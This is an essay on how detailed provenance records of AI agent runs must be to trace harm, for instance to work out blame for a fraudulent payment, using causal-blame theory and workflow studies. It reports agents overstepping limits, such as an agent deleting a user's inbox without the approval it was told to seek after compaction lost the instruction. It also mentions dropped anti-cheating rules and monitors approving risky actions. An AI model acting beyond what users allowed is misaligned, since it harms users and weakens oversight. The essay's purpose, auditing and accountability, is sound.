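# How Detailed AI Agent Records Must Be to Trace Harm to Its Cause

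## Provenance records, levels of detail and blame

Provenance is a record of the data, steps and actors that produced a result, and of the links between them. People use it to decide whether to trust a document, to repeat a calculation, or to find where an error entered. Investigators can also use it when an AI agent that works with several tools causes harm. They have to trace the outcome back to the decisions behind it, with little evidence beyond what someone chose to record. How far back they can trace it depends on the record's granularity, the level of detail at which it captures steps, their contents and the links between them.

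### How an agent pipeline works

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In each round of the loop, ordinary software sends the model a text containing its instructions and what has happened so far. The model replies with text, which is sometimes a request to use a tool, such as searching a database, opening an email or making a payment. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A step is one model call or one tool call. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, and the transcript is the ordered text of that run.

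Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the software stores outside the current text for the agent to read later. A pipeline may contain several agents, each working from its own text and passing short messages to the others. Anthropic describes helper agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and often return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a run nears the limit, many systems use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary so that the model can continue. The guide warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".

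Compaction can also make the transcript differ from the exact input (the full text that the model receives on a given call). In one mode that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the developer's program keeps appending messages to the conversation, while Anthropic's servers drop everything before the summary from the input. A developer who saves that conversation can have a complete transcript that includes messages the model was no longer receiving.

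### A payment that went wrong

In an invented case, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent looks up a supplier in the company's register, which lists the bank account the company has paid before. It then reads an email, apparently from the supplier, that gives new bank details, which the mail tool labels "unverified". The run has grown long, so the software compacts it into a summary that keeps the new account number but omits the word "unverified". A separate checking agent receives a payment request based on the summary and approves it. The payment agent sends 48,000 euros to the account in the email, which does not belong to the supplier.

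Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenClaw agent she ran on her own computer deleted her inbox, although she had told it to ask first. She had tried the workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The programmer Simon Willison quoted her on his weblog: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

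Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five ways of telling the agent to carry on. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In a wider set of tests, the summaries kept on average only 17% of user conditions like this one.

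Information tends to survive summarising if the agent can find it again. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents kept their goal and their progress across compactions because they could re-read their files. But the first summary lost about one of the three rules against cheating in a programming task, because the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced. The payment agent is in a slightly better position, since it could open the email again and find the label, but the summary gives it no reason to look. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summarising and memory steps often drop the fact that a claim is unverified, and that models acting as safety monitors then tend to approve risky actions more often.

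### Entities, activities and agents

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes provenance using three classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a web page, a dataset or a car. An activity is a process that takes time and makes, changes or uses entities. An agent is something that bears "some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. "Agent" here is broader than "AI agent" because it can also mean a person, a company or any other piece of software. The payment run has at least three agents in this sense: the paying agent, the checking agent and the company.

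Two relations join activities to entities. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. In the payment run, the compaction used the email text and the register entry and generated the summary. The check used the summary and generated the approval. The payment used the approval and generated the transfer. An investigator starts at the transfer and follows the links back to the approval, the summary and then the email.

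W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example of such a search. A blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance describes the activity of compiling the chart and two more specific activities within it, combining the data by region and drawing the graphic. From this she learns who did the work and what role each input played. She finds nothing wrong in the compilation, so she opens the government dataset behind it and sees that data for one postal district is missing. The provenance links lead her to the dataset, but she has to read the data to find the error. If the record had kept only the dataset's name and the agency had since overwritten the data, she could not have found the error.

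The relations "used" and "was generated by" don't show which inputs influenced an output, and this matters a good deal for agents. The compaction used both the register entry and the email, so the backward path from the transfer leads to two account numbers and doesn't show which one reached the bank. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but one would not normally say that the painting derives from it. PROV therefore has a separate relation for derivation, which requires that the earlier entity influenced the later one in some way, but it doesn't specify how to establish that influence. This gap is small for a chart program. A language model, however, receives its whole input at once, and almost everything in that input may or may not have influenced the output.

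### Five levels of record

The amount that a company might keep about an agent's run varies enormously. Five levels cover most of the range.

| Level | What it holds | What it would show of the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run record | The task, the agent's identity, the times and the final outcome | This agent sent 48,000 euros to this account at this time |
| 2. Call record | Adds every model output and every tool call with its arguments and result, in order | The email result had the label "unverified", the summary lacked it, and the checking agent approved |
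| 3. Full-input record | Adds the exact input of every model call and the system's configuration | The checking agent never received the label |
| 4. Value record | Adds links showing which earlier data each tool argument came from | The account number in the payment call came from the email, by way of the summary |
| 5. Replayable record | Adds the saved state needed to restart the run from a chosen step | Whether the money still goes out when someone puts the label back and reruns |

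A full-input record shows what the checking agent was given, which a call record does not. With a call record, the investigator can read the email, the summary and the approval, and will probably guess that the checking agent worked from the summary alone. But some pipelines also pass along the original email. If this one did, the checking agent received the warning and approved anyway, which is a different failure.

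A value record adds less in this run than in most, because the fraudulent account number first appears in the email and an investigator could match the digits by eye. Matching fails when the same value occurs in two sources, or when the model has reworded or calculated it.

The numbered levels are only a rough ranking, because the detail of the steps, the completeness of their content, the links between them and the saved state can each vary independently. A company worried about privacy might log the name and time of every call but blank out the contents. A payment system might tag each account number with the identifier of the email it came from but never store the email. Hourly snapshots of a whole machine save plenty of state but give no readable account of what the agent did. Detail can also vary within a single record. In W3C's chart example, the provenance of the chart is much more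 detailed than that of the government data, which contained the error.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this independence that developers with money to spend on better records should keep logging at the level of steps and spend it on the means to replay runs, rather than on logging down to individual tokens. An ordinary call log already supplies the "used" and "generated" links, and a finer log supplies more of the same. No amount of logging will establish whether one step depended on another. That takes replay, removing a piece of the input and running again, or tracking how information flows through the system while it runs.

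This seems right, but it assumes that the log records every step. Where the exact inputs are missing, adding them makes it possible to answer a new question, as with the checking agent above.

The same survey also sorts links by whether the running software emitted them, a person or model inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them. Declared links are the weakest. If the payment agent wrote "using the account on file" just before it paid, that would be a declared link, and in this run it would be false.

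### What happened, why, and whose fault

"What caused the loss?" runs together at least four questions, and they need different evidence.

A call record shows most of what happened, including the order of events and the contents of the email, the summary and the approval.

To establish *what influenced what*, the investigator needs the exact inputs and the links between values. An input can influence an action without justifying it. The email led to the payment but gave no good reason for making it. Much of the work on agent provenance addresses influence. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) lists four queries that a provenance graph should support, all of them about influence, such as where erroneous data originated and through which decisions it spread.

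The but-for test is a common way to identify causes. An event passes if the outcome would not have occurred had that event been different. Without the email, the money would presumably have gone to the old account. If the checking agent had refused, and the system had respected the refusal, no money would have been sent. The email and the agent's failure to refuse therefore both pass. So does the fact that the company owed the supplier money, which nobody would call the cause of the loss. The test admits too many events, and formal definitions of cause exist partly to narrow it.

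It can also be hard to apply. Whether the payment would have stopped if the summary had kept the word "unverified" appears to depend on which model was reading it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models decide whether to approve expenses against a remembered budget figure that was out of date and too high. When the memory stated the figure without qualification, every model decided wrongly about two times in three. When a label marked the figure as recorded earlier and not reconciled, Claude Sonnet's wrong decisions fell from 67% to 6%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 66%. These were small constructed scenarios about budgets, not bank details, but the same difficulty applies to payments. Two payment runs could leave identical transcripts even though keeping the word would have stopped the payment in only one of them.

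Chance also makes it harder to trace harm to its cause. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the summary lost the user's instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. When the user restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction clearly made deletion more likely, but a single rerun without a deletion does not prove that the loss caused the deletion in a particular session. The investigator may only be able to say how often deletion follows when the instruction is lost.

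*Who is to blame?* Suppose the investigator has a replayable record and has answered the earlier questions. The email came from a fraudster, the summary dropped the label, and the checking agent refuses in most reruns with the label restored. The fraudster is plainly at fault, but one reader of this evidence may also blame the company, another the developer who wrote the compaction prompt, and another the bank. They agree about what happened but disagree about what each party should have done, and the standard for judging that has to come from outside the log.

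Some standards of this kind already exist. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recommends using a secondary channel or two-factor authentication to verify requests to change account information. By that standard, the company should not have let an email alone redirect a payment, whether a clerk or an agent was handling it. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), payment service providers must also offer a check, for euro transfers, of whether the payee's name matches the account details. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, gives 9 October 2025 as the date for euro countries and July 2027 for other EU members, and notes that payers receive the result before they initiate the payment. If the company's bank offered no such check, some of the blame may move to the bank. If the check returned "no match" and the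 payment tool discarded the result, blame moves back towards whoever built the tool. A log can record the "no match" result, but a rule is needed to establish that paying after it was a failure.

When Kwon gave an access-control agent a reliable directory to compare with its false memory, none of the three models tested wrongly granted access. The checking agent could have used the supplier register in the same way, but apparently had no access to it. Whether the pipeline's designers were careless to leave it out depends on what one expects of a competent designer.

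The company could also log its rules, since a PROV record can include a plan, meaning the steps that an agent was supposed to follow. An investigator could then compare the plan with the run to see whether an agent broke the company's policy. This would not reveal a bad policy, such as one that let the checking agent approve changed bank details based on a summary. PROV can also record that the paying agent acted on behalf of the company, and that the company retains some responsibility, but not whether either of them fell short. Yue blamed herself for the loss of her inbox, calling it a "rookie mistake". Someone else could read the same messages, in which she told the agent to stop and it carried on deleting, and blame the people who built it.

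## When a provenance graph can name a cause

The but-for test includes events that nobody would blame, such as the company's debt to its supplier. It can also miss events that plainly matter. Suppose the company adds a second checking agent, and its payment tool sends the money if either agent approves. Agents A and B both approve the fraudulent request. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released the money. Neither approval therefore passes the test, even though the payment required at least one of them.

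Suppose instead that the tool needs both approvals. Either refusal would then have stopped the payment, so both approvals pass. But the provenance links are the same in both cases, because the payment used approval A and approval B each time. The cases differ only in the payment tool's internal rule, which the links don't contain.

### Steps as functions

In *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, Cheney (2010) proposed reading a provenance graph as a structural causal model, to give its links the mathematical meaning needed to infer causes from them. At the time, researchers were drafting the Open Provenance Model, a common format for exchanging provenance between systems. They described its links as running from cause to effect but did not define them mathematically, so nobody could check whether an inference from a graph was valid.

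A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of others. Some variables, called exogenous, stand for background conditions that the model takes as given. For the payment, let E = 1 if the fraudulent email arrives, A = 1 if agent A approves, B = 1 if agent B approves, and W = 1 if money goes to the wrong account. If either approval is enough, the equation is

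W = E and (A or B)

and if the tool needs both, it is

W = E and A and B.

To keep the model small, background conditions set E, A and B directly, and in the actual run all three equal 1.

Cheney uses the definition of cause from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2001), which treats each equation as a separate mechanism that someone could change without altering the others. To find out what would have happened if A had refused, one sets A to 0, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates W. The equations run in one direction only, so forcing W to 0, say by unplugging the payment server, does not change anyone's approval.

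Cheney uses a cake as an example. The provenance graph shows that the mixing step used flour, sugar, eggs, butter and water, and that the baking step used the batter and a pan. In the matching causal model, the mixing step succeeds if all five ingredients are present and nothing unforeseen happens. An exogenous variable represents unforeseen events, which for the baking step could include an oven that explodes once in a hundred bakes. The two diagrams look almost identical, but only the causal model has a function at each step. Without those functions, the provenance graph can't be used to work out what would have happened if the eggs had been left out.

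Cheney grades such a record by how much it correctly predicts. Suppose the process Y = X + 1, Z = 2Y runs with X = 3. A record containing only the constants Y = 4 and Z = 8 reproduces the run, so it is a *pointwise* approximation. It is no use for causal questions, because if someone forces Y to 10, the process gives Z = 20 but the record still gives 8. A *local* approximation also predicts what this run would have produced if someone had fixed any of its intermediate values. A *global* approximation does the same for every possible starting input. Investigating a single loss requires only a local approximation. An agent's call record alone is at best pointwise, because it does not show what any step would have done with a different input.

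A record can support good predictions without being a good explanation. Someone who keeps the program and its inputs can predict the effect of any change by rerunning it, but Cheney considers this nearly useless as an explanation for people who cannot debug the program. Recording everything does not solve this either, because Cheney asks whether "everything" includes what the programmer had for breakfast or each molecular interaction, and there is no obvious place to stop.

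### What a backward search finds

The Open Provenance Model included rules for inferring new links from recorded ones. If a step used y and generated x, then x derives from y, and derivations join into chains. An investigator who applies these rules to the mistaken payment gets everything it derives from, directly or indirectly. Cheney describes the rules as "complete, but unsound" with respect to actual causes, meaning that they find all the causes but also some things that were not causes. The supplier's old account number is an example of the latter, since a different one would probably have changed nothing.

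A backward search is therefore better at ruling out causes than at identifying them. If the graph has no path from a second email to the payment, that email did not cause the payment, provided the record has no missing links. An agent's developer can rarely guarantee that.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer. Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but allow it to run in altered versions of the situation. In their original definition, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

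1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a choice of values for some of the other variables, under which
   - (a) the outcome does not occur if X takes some different value, and
   - (b) the outcome does occur if X keeps the value x, even when any of the variables outside the contingency go back to their actual values.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. If it combines several events, no smaller selection of them meets conditions 1 and 2.

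Without condition 3, lighting a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

For agent A's approval, the contingency is B = 0. If A is also 0, then W = 1 and (0 or 0) = 0, so (a) holds. If A stays at 1, then W = 1 and (1 or 0) = 1, and returning E to its actual value of 1 makes no difference, so (b) holds. A's approval is therefore a cause, and so is B's by the same reasoning. The email needs no contingency, since E = 0 alone gives W = 0.

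Condition (b) matters when one event causes an outcome before another event can. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In the payment case, A's approval might reach the tool first and release the money, and B's might arrive a second later. The equation W = E and (A or B) cannot show which approval released the money, so the model needs two more variables, RA for the tool acting on A's approval and RB for the tool acting on B's.

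RA = A
RB = B and not RA
W = E and (RA or RB)

In the actual run, RA = 1 and RB = 0. To show that B's approval was a cause, one would try the contingency A = 0. Condition (a) holds, because no money leaves if nobody approves. But (b) fails, because when RB is restored to its actual value of 0, the money stays even though B approved. Only A's approval is a cause. An investigator can reach this result only if the log shows which approval the tool acted on, or at least the order in which the approvals arrived.

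The original definition counted some events as causes when they were not, because a contingency can give variables values they never had. In a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man loads his own gun and kills the prisoner. The definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because it would have determined whether the prisoner died if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened condition (b) in the 2005 journal version of their paper to exclude such cases.

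*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later made a simpler change, which lets a contingency freeze variables only at the values they actually had. Condition (b) then holds automatically, so the definition no longer needs it.

This changes the result for the two approvers. B actually approved, so the only permitted contingency involving B keeps its approval at 1, and A's refusal then makes no difference. A's approval is not a cause by itself, and neither is B's. Setting both to 0 stops the payment, but setting only one to 0 does not, so the two approvals together are a cause and each is *part of a cause*. The email is still a cause by itself. Halpern sees merit in both versions. The original matches how people ordinarily call each event a cause, while the modified one distinguishes the case where either approval suffices from the case where the tool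 needs both. The modified result seems more useful for an incident investigation because it shows that repairing one agent would not have stopped the payment.

However, the result depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. The same thing happens here if we add variables for whether the money left on A's approval alone, on B's alone, or on both. "A alone" and "B alone" were both 0 in the actual run. If we hold them at 0, a refusal by either A or B stops the payment, so each approval becomes a full cause, although nothing about the payment has changed. Halpern defends this by arguing that someone who puts the mechanism into the model evidently cares about it. He and Pearl also argue that disputes about causes should be disputes about which model is better, as they often are in court. This is a reasonable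 defence of the theory, but in practice the person who designed the log has already chosen many of the variables, and may have been the developer of the agent under investigation.

All of these versions count the company's debt to its supplier as a cause, because the debt passes the but-for test and Halpern proves that any single event that does so is a cause under all of them. The modeller can exclude the debt by making it exogenous, that is, a background condition, since background conditions cannot be causes. Another option is to add assumptions about what is normal, as *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) proposed.

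### Responsibility and blame

Under these definitions, an event either is or is not a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1.

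Under the original definition, the email in the payment case has k = 0 and responsibility 1. A's approval becomes decisive once B's changes, so it has k = 1 and responsibility 1/2, and the same is true of B's approval. The three values add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total.

If any one of ten checking agents could release the money and all ten approved, each would have responsibility 1/10. A company could thus lower every checker's score by adding more checkers, which would also make a wrong payment easier. The score measures how replaceable an event was. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, but it is a poor guide to who did badly.

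Their notion of blame takes account of knowledge by averaging an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable it thought each one. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

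To apply the calculation to agent A with invented probabilities, suppose A received only the summary, put the chance of fraud at 1%, and assumed B would approve. Its blame for the wrong payment is then 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. If its input had included the word "unverified", it might have put the chance at 40%, and its blame would be 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. If it also believed it was the only checker, its blame would be 0.4.

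No log contains these probabilities. Even a full-input record only limits what A could have known about this payment, and does not show how likely A thought fraud was. A language model may not even have a settled estimate of that kind. Chockler and Halpern point out that courts may care more about what someone should have known. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient. The formula works with either set of beliefs but provides no basis for choosing between them. Chockler and Halpern also leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, both of which they say moral responsibility requires.

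### How hard it is to find causes

Checking these definitions by hand is easy with four variables, but the number of contingencies grows quickly. Under the original definition, a contingency can leave out each remaining yes-or-no variable, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Forty such variables give 3^40 combinations, or about 12 billion billion.

Better methods avoid some of this work, but probably not all of it. Cheney draws on a result by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard, even when every variable is yes-or-no. Nobody knows an efficient general method for any NP-hard problem. By contrast, the inference rules of the Open Provenance Model belong to Datalog, a query language whose queries computers can evaluate in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. So unless P = NP, no set of such rules can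 pick out the actual causes in every provenance graph.

Halpern's modified definition is easier to compute, but deciding whether a single event is a cause is still NP-complete, so Cheney's conclusion still holds, though only for the worst case. An investigator with a correct model of a few decisions could try every contingency in moments, but getting the model right would be much harder.

Cheney modestly describes the result as an application of known theorems to informal claims about provenance, and notes that a different theory of causation might lead to a different conclusion. He considers only graphs without loops in which each step has one output. He leaves open how to treat processes that run at the same time and interact, as the agents in a multi-agent pipeline often do.

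### Causes of a database answer

The problem is much easier in databases, where the steps are simple and fully known. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) describe a user who wants to know which genres Tim Burton has worked in and searches a film database for directors called Burton. The results include "Music" and "Musical", which is surprising for a director of dark fantasy. Tracing the provenance of those two answers yields 137 database rows, too many to be much help.

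Meliou and colleagues therefore adapted the definitions of cause and responsibility to rows. A row is a cause of an answer if deleting it makes the answer disappear, possibly only after some other rows have been deleted. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + the smallest number of other rows that must be deleted first). For the answer "Musical", the film *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical, scores 1/3. The rows for three different directors called Burton also score 1/3, which shows that the search was ambiguous. *Manon Lescaut*, a film by Humphrey Burton, scores only 1/5.

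They also proved that finding all the causes takes polynomial time for conjunctive queries, which combine tables and return whatever meets every condition. The method lists the combinations of rows that would each produce the answer, then removes any combination that contains a smaller one. Every row in the remaining combinations is a cause. The payment rule has the same form, since W = E and (A or B) is equivalent to (E and A) or (E and B). Neither combination contains the other, so E, A and B are all causes, as they are under the original definition. Computing responsibility is harder. Among queries that use each table only once, some allow it to be computed efficiently and others make it NP-hard, depending on how the tables connect.

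Ranking rows this way can help find errors. In *Bringing Provenance to its Full Potential using Causal Reasoning*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and Suciu searched a database of automatically collected facts for the official languages of countries that have more than one. Greek appeared in the results. Of the five rows behind it, three tied for the top score of 1/2. Two of those three were false, listing English as an official language of Greece and Greek as an official language of Egypt. Meliou and colleagues warn that each error's score falls as the number of errors grows, which is also the problem with the ten approvers.

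### Values, and steps that someone can evaluate

To apply any of these definitions, an investigator needs the values that passed between the steps as well as the links. Without the values, the investigator can't establish what happened or freeze a variable at its actual value. The investigator also needs to work out what each step would have produced from inputs it never received. This is simple for a database query or the payment tool, because anyone with the code can run it with A = 0 and B = 0.

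A language model that samples its output meets this requirement only probabilistically. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, moves chance into the exogenous variables, so the equations stay deterministic and one can speak of the probability that one event caused another. For a language model, the exogenous variables would include the random draws that select each word. Rerunning the agent many times with a given input gives an estimate of how often it approves, but doesn't show what the same draws would have produced with a different input.

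Suppose a checking agent approves in 90% of runs when the "unverified" label is missing and in 20% when it is present. In the actual run, the label was missing and the agent approved. The probability that it would have refused if the label had been present could be anywhere from 78% to 89%. It is 78% if every random draw that leads to approval with the label would also have led to approval without it, and higher if some would not. Further reruns would make the 90% and 20% estimates more precise, but they would not determine where in the resulting range the probability lies.

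## Scientific workflows: coarse and fine records compared

Scientific workflows often provide the recorded values that the definitions of cause require, along with steps that someone can rerun with different inputs. A workflow of this kind is a chain of programs that pass files or tables to one another, and many of these programs always give the same output for the same input. This makes workflows useful for studying what a detailed record adds and how much overhead it creates. Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2012), in *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, described one workflow at two levels of detail and measured the overhead of the finer one.

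### A car dealership at two levels of detail

Their system, Lipstick, records provenance for programs in Pig Latin, a language for processing large tables. In their running example, a buyer asks for a car model, and the workflow passes the request to four modules, one for each dealership. Each module checks its database for cars of that model in stock, recent sales of the model and earlier requests from the same buyer. It then calculates and stores a bid. Another module picks the lowest bid, which the buyer accepts or declines. If the buyer declines and later asks for the same model again, each dealer looks up its previous bid and offers the same price or a lower one. The result can therefore depend on what earlier runs left in a module's database, which Amsterdamer and colleagues call its state. An AI agent's results can depend on its memory notes in the same way.

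The coarse graph represents every module as a closed box. It has a node for each call to a module, linked to that call's inputs and outputs, and it assumes that each output depends on every input. It shows what the buyer asked for, what each dealer bid and who made the sale. It does not show which cars a dealer had in stock, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a Honda Civic on the lot affected the sale of a VW Jetta.

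The fine graph records the operations inside the module. Suppose dealer 1 has an Accord and two Civics, and the buyer wants a Civic. The module matches the request against the stock table and gets two rows, one for each Civic. It groups the rows by model, counts them, and passes the count of 2 to a function called CalcBid, which returns a bid of $20,000. In the graph, links run from the request and the two Civics through nodes for these operations to the bid, but no path runs from the Accord to the bid.

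The nodes also show how inputs combined. A node marked "·" needed all of its inputs, as each matched row needed both the request and the car, while a node marked "+" could have come from any one of its inputs. The payment graphs with two checking agents lacked this information. In Lipstick, the transfer would be marked "·" if the tool needed both approvals and "+" if either was enough.

Lipstick works out these marks from the program, using a fixed rule for each Pig Latin operation. It has no such rule for CalcBid, an outside function, so it links the bid to all of CalcBid's inputs. It would likewise link a language model's output to all of the model's inputs. In the payment run, this kind of tracking could show which register row a lookup returned, but not what happened inside the compaction that dropped the word "unverified".

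### Changing the level of detail after the run

An operation called ZoomOut replaces a module's internal steps and state with a single node, and ZoomIn restores them. Zooming out of every module turns the fine graph into the coarse one. An investigator can therefore start from the overview, find the dealer who made the sale, and open only that dealer's module. All calls to the same module have to open or close together because they share state. This approach requires the system to have captured the fine graph, not only the coarse one.

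Lipstick can also determine what would have disappeared without a particular item, which amounts to a but-for test that needs no rerun. It deletes the item's node, then repeatedly deletes any "·" node that has lost an input and any other node that has lost all its inputs, until none are left to delete. Deleting the buyer's request removes nearly the whole graph. Deleting one of the two Civics changes the count to 1, but the bid remains.

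Because the bid remains in the graph after that Civic is deleted, Amsterdamer and colleagues conclude that the bid's calculation did not depend on the car. The dealer would still have made a bid, but the price might have been different with one Civic in stock. Checking this would require running CalcBid with a count of 1. Amsterdamer and colleagues acknowledge that the graph left after a deletion may not correspond to any actual run.

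### What the fine record ruled out, and what it cost

The largest dealership test had 20,000 cars and 10,000 executions of the workflow. Each sale depended on an average of 415 cars, about 2% of the stock, and on two buyer inputs. In the coarse graph, each sale would have appeared to depend on every car and all 10,000 buyer inputs, about 70 times as many candidates.

The 2% follows almost directly from how the test was set up. The benchmark gave each of the four dealerships 5,000 cars and assigned each car one of 12 models at random, so each dealership had about 417 cars of each model. The fine graph could narrow the search to the cars that the winning dealer had counted only because the dealer's module had ignored the others. In a second benchmark, based on weather stations in the Russian Arctic, a station could report the lowest temperature in its entire history, and a fine record of that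 calculation leads back to every observation. A language model with a long input is probably closer to the weather station, since any part of the input may have affected its output.

Capturing the fine graph slowed the dealership workflow. When each dealership had made 10 bids, an execution on a laptop took 2.7 seconds without tracking and 7 seconds with it, averaged over five runs. At 100 bids, the times were 3.8 and 11.9 seconds. The ratio of the tracked time to the untracked time rose from about 2.6 to 3.1 because each new bid depended on a longer history. In the Arctic workflows, which had 24 stations, tracking added 16.5% to the running time when the stations worked in parallel and 35% when they worked one after another. This overhead did not grow with the number of past executions.

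Amsterdamer and colleagues call this overhead manageable. That seems fair for an analysis that runs overnight, but a company might well refuse to make a live service three times slower.

Once the graph was built, querying it was fast. The number of nodes grew roughly in line with the number of executions, and loading the dealership graph into memory took less than 8 seconds. Zooming out of the dealer modules, which meant hiding up to 115,000 calls, then took at most about 2 seconds. Most deletions took less than a millisecond.

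### Storing the recipe instead of the results

Groth, Deelman and colleagues (2010) made the opposite choice in *Pipeline-Centric Provenance Model*. Their example is Montage, an application that builds mosaics of the sky from telescope images. It projects the images onto a common grid, evens out their backgrounds and adds them together. A mosaic two degrees square takes about 1,000 separate tasks, and most of the intermediate data is of no interest once the mosaic is finished.

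Their package therefore leaves out the intermediate images and keeps what someone would need to recreate them: the input images, the workflow description with its parameter settings, and a reference to a virtual machine image, a file that preserves the entire software environment. To answer a question about an intermediate image, a user finds the part of the workflow that produced it and reruns that part. Groth and colleagues had not yet automated this.

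The package took about 70% less storage on average than keeping everything. For the largest mosaic, eight degrees square, the intermediate images took up 38 GB of the 56 GB total. The published file sizes yield a 70% saving only if the package also keeps the finished mosaic, which the published list of its contents omits. Without it, the saving in the largest case would be about 92%.

Answering a question later means rerunning the workflow. Rerunning the largest mosaic took just over two hours on a rented Amazon server and cost $2.40, while mosaics of two or four degrees took less than half an hour and cost 80 cents. This is worthwhile if people rarely ask questions, as Groth and colleagues assume. Some projects may have little choice but to rerun their workflows. Groth and colleagues cite a survey telescope, then in planning, that would produce 30 terabytes a night and eventually several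 hundred petabytes of processed data, too much to archive permanently.

The package doesn't fit neatly into any of the five levels of record. It can restart a run, like a replayable record, but it holds almost none of the intermediate outputs that even a call record would keep.

### When a rerun produces something else

Groth and colleagues limit their method to deterministic workflows, which give the same outputs whenever they get the same inputs. The workflow must run without human intervention or special hardware, and someone must be able to assemble all its components in one place. Its data should come from well-documented sources, and an archive must preserve any of that data the package doesn't contain. These conditions exclude workflows that rely on other people's online services, a person steering the computation, or truly random numbers.

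When a process is not deterministic, rerunning it may produce a different intermediate result from the one that led to the harm. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, a quarter of the summaries kept the user's instruction. Suppose an investigator had only the recipe for a session whose summary lost the instruction. Rerunning it might well produce a summary that kept the instruction, and the investigator might then wrongly rule out compaction as the cause.

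The payment agent fails most of the other conditions. It may call a model that another company hosts and can change or withdraw. It reads emails that someone can delete, and it may have to wait for a person's approval.

Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues (2012), in *Why workflows break*, found that some stored workflows stop running or reproducing their results, largely because the resources they need are volatile. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, tested 443 Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, text and results, from repositories mentioned in biomedical papers. They automatically rebuilt each repository's software environment and ran the notebooks again. This fixed two-thirds of the earlier failures caused by missing or incompatible software, but 53.7% of the notebooks still matched their original outputs poorly, mainly because the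 code crashed or gave random results. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) reports that only 26% of 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, reproduced their original performance in a current software environment.

Neither test is quite fair to the pipeline-centric package, because it preserves the original environment, whereas Samuel and colleagues had to infer which software each notebook needed. A saved machine image would have prevented some of the crashes, but it would not have made random results repeatable or restored a dataset that was no longer online.

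### Fine in what sense?

In *TRACEs* (2026), Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues keep the intermediate files and write a provenance record into each one. They ran the same genetic analysis on eight sets of *E. coli* sequencing data, and the number of genetic variants it found ranged from 4 to 790. They established from the records, without rerunning anything, that all eight analyses had used the same reference genome, software and commands, and that only the sequencing data differed.

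This elimination works if the steps are deterministic and the records omit nothing relevant. It doesn't show which property of the data mattered, and the datasets differed in several, including DNA read length and the proportion of duplicates. The intermediate files for eight datasets took up 67 GiB, even in a storage format that cut their size by about 59%. Every test ran with provenance capture switched on, so its overhead is still unknown.

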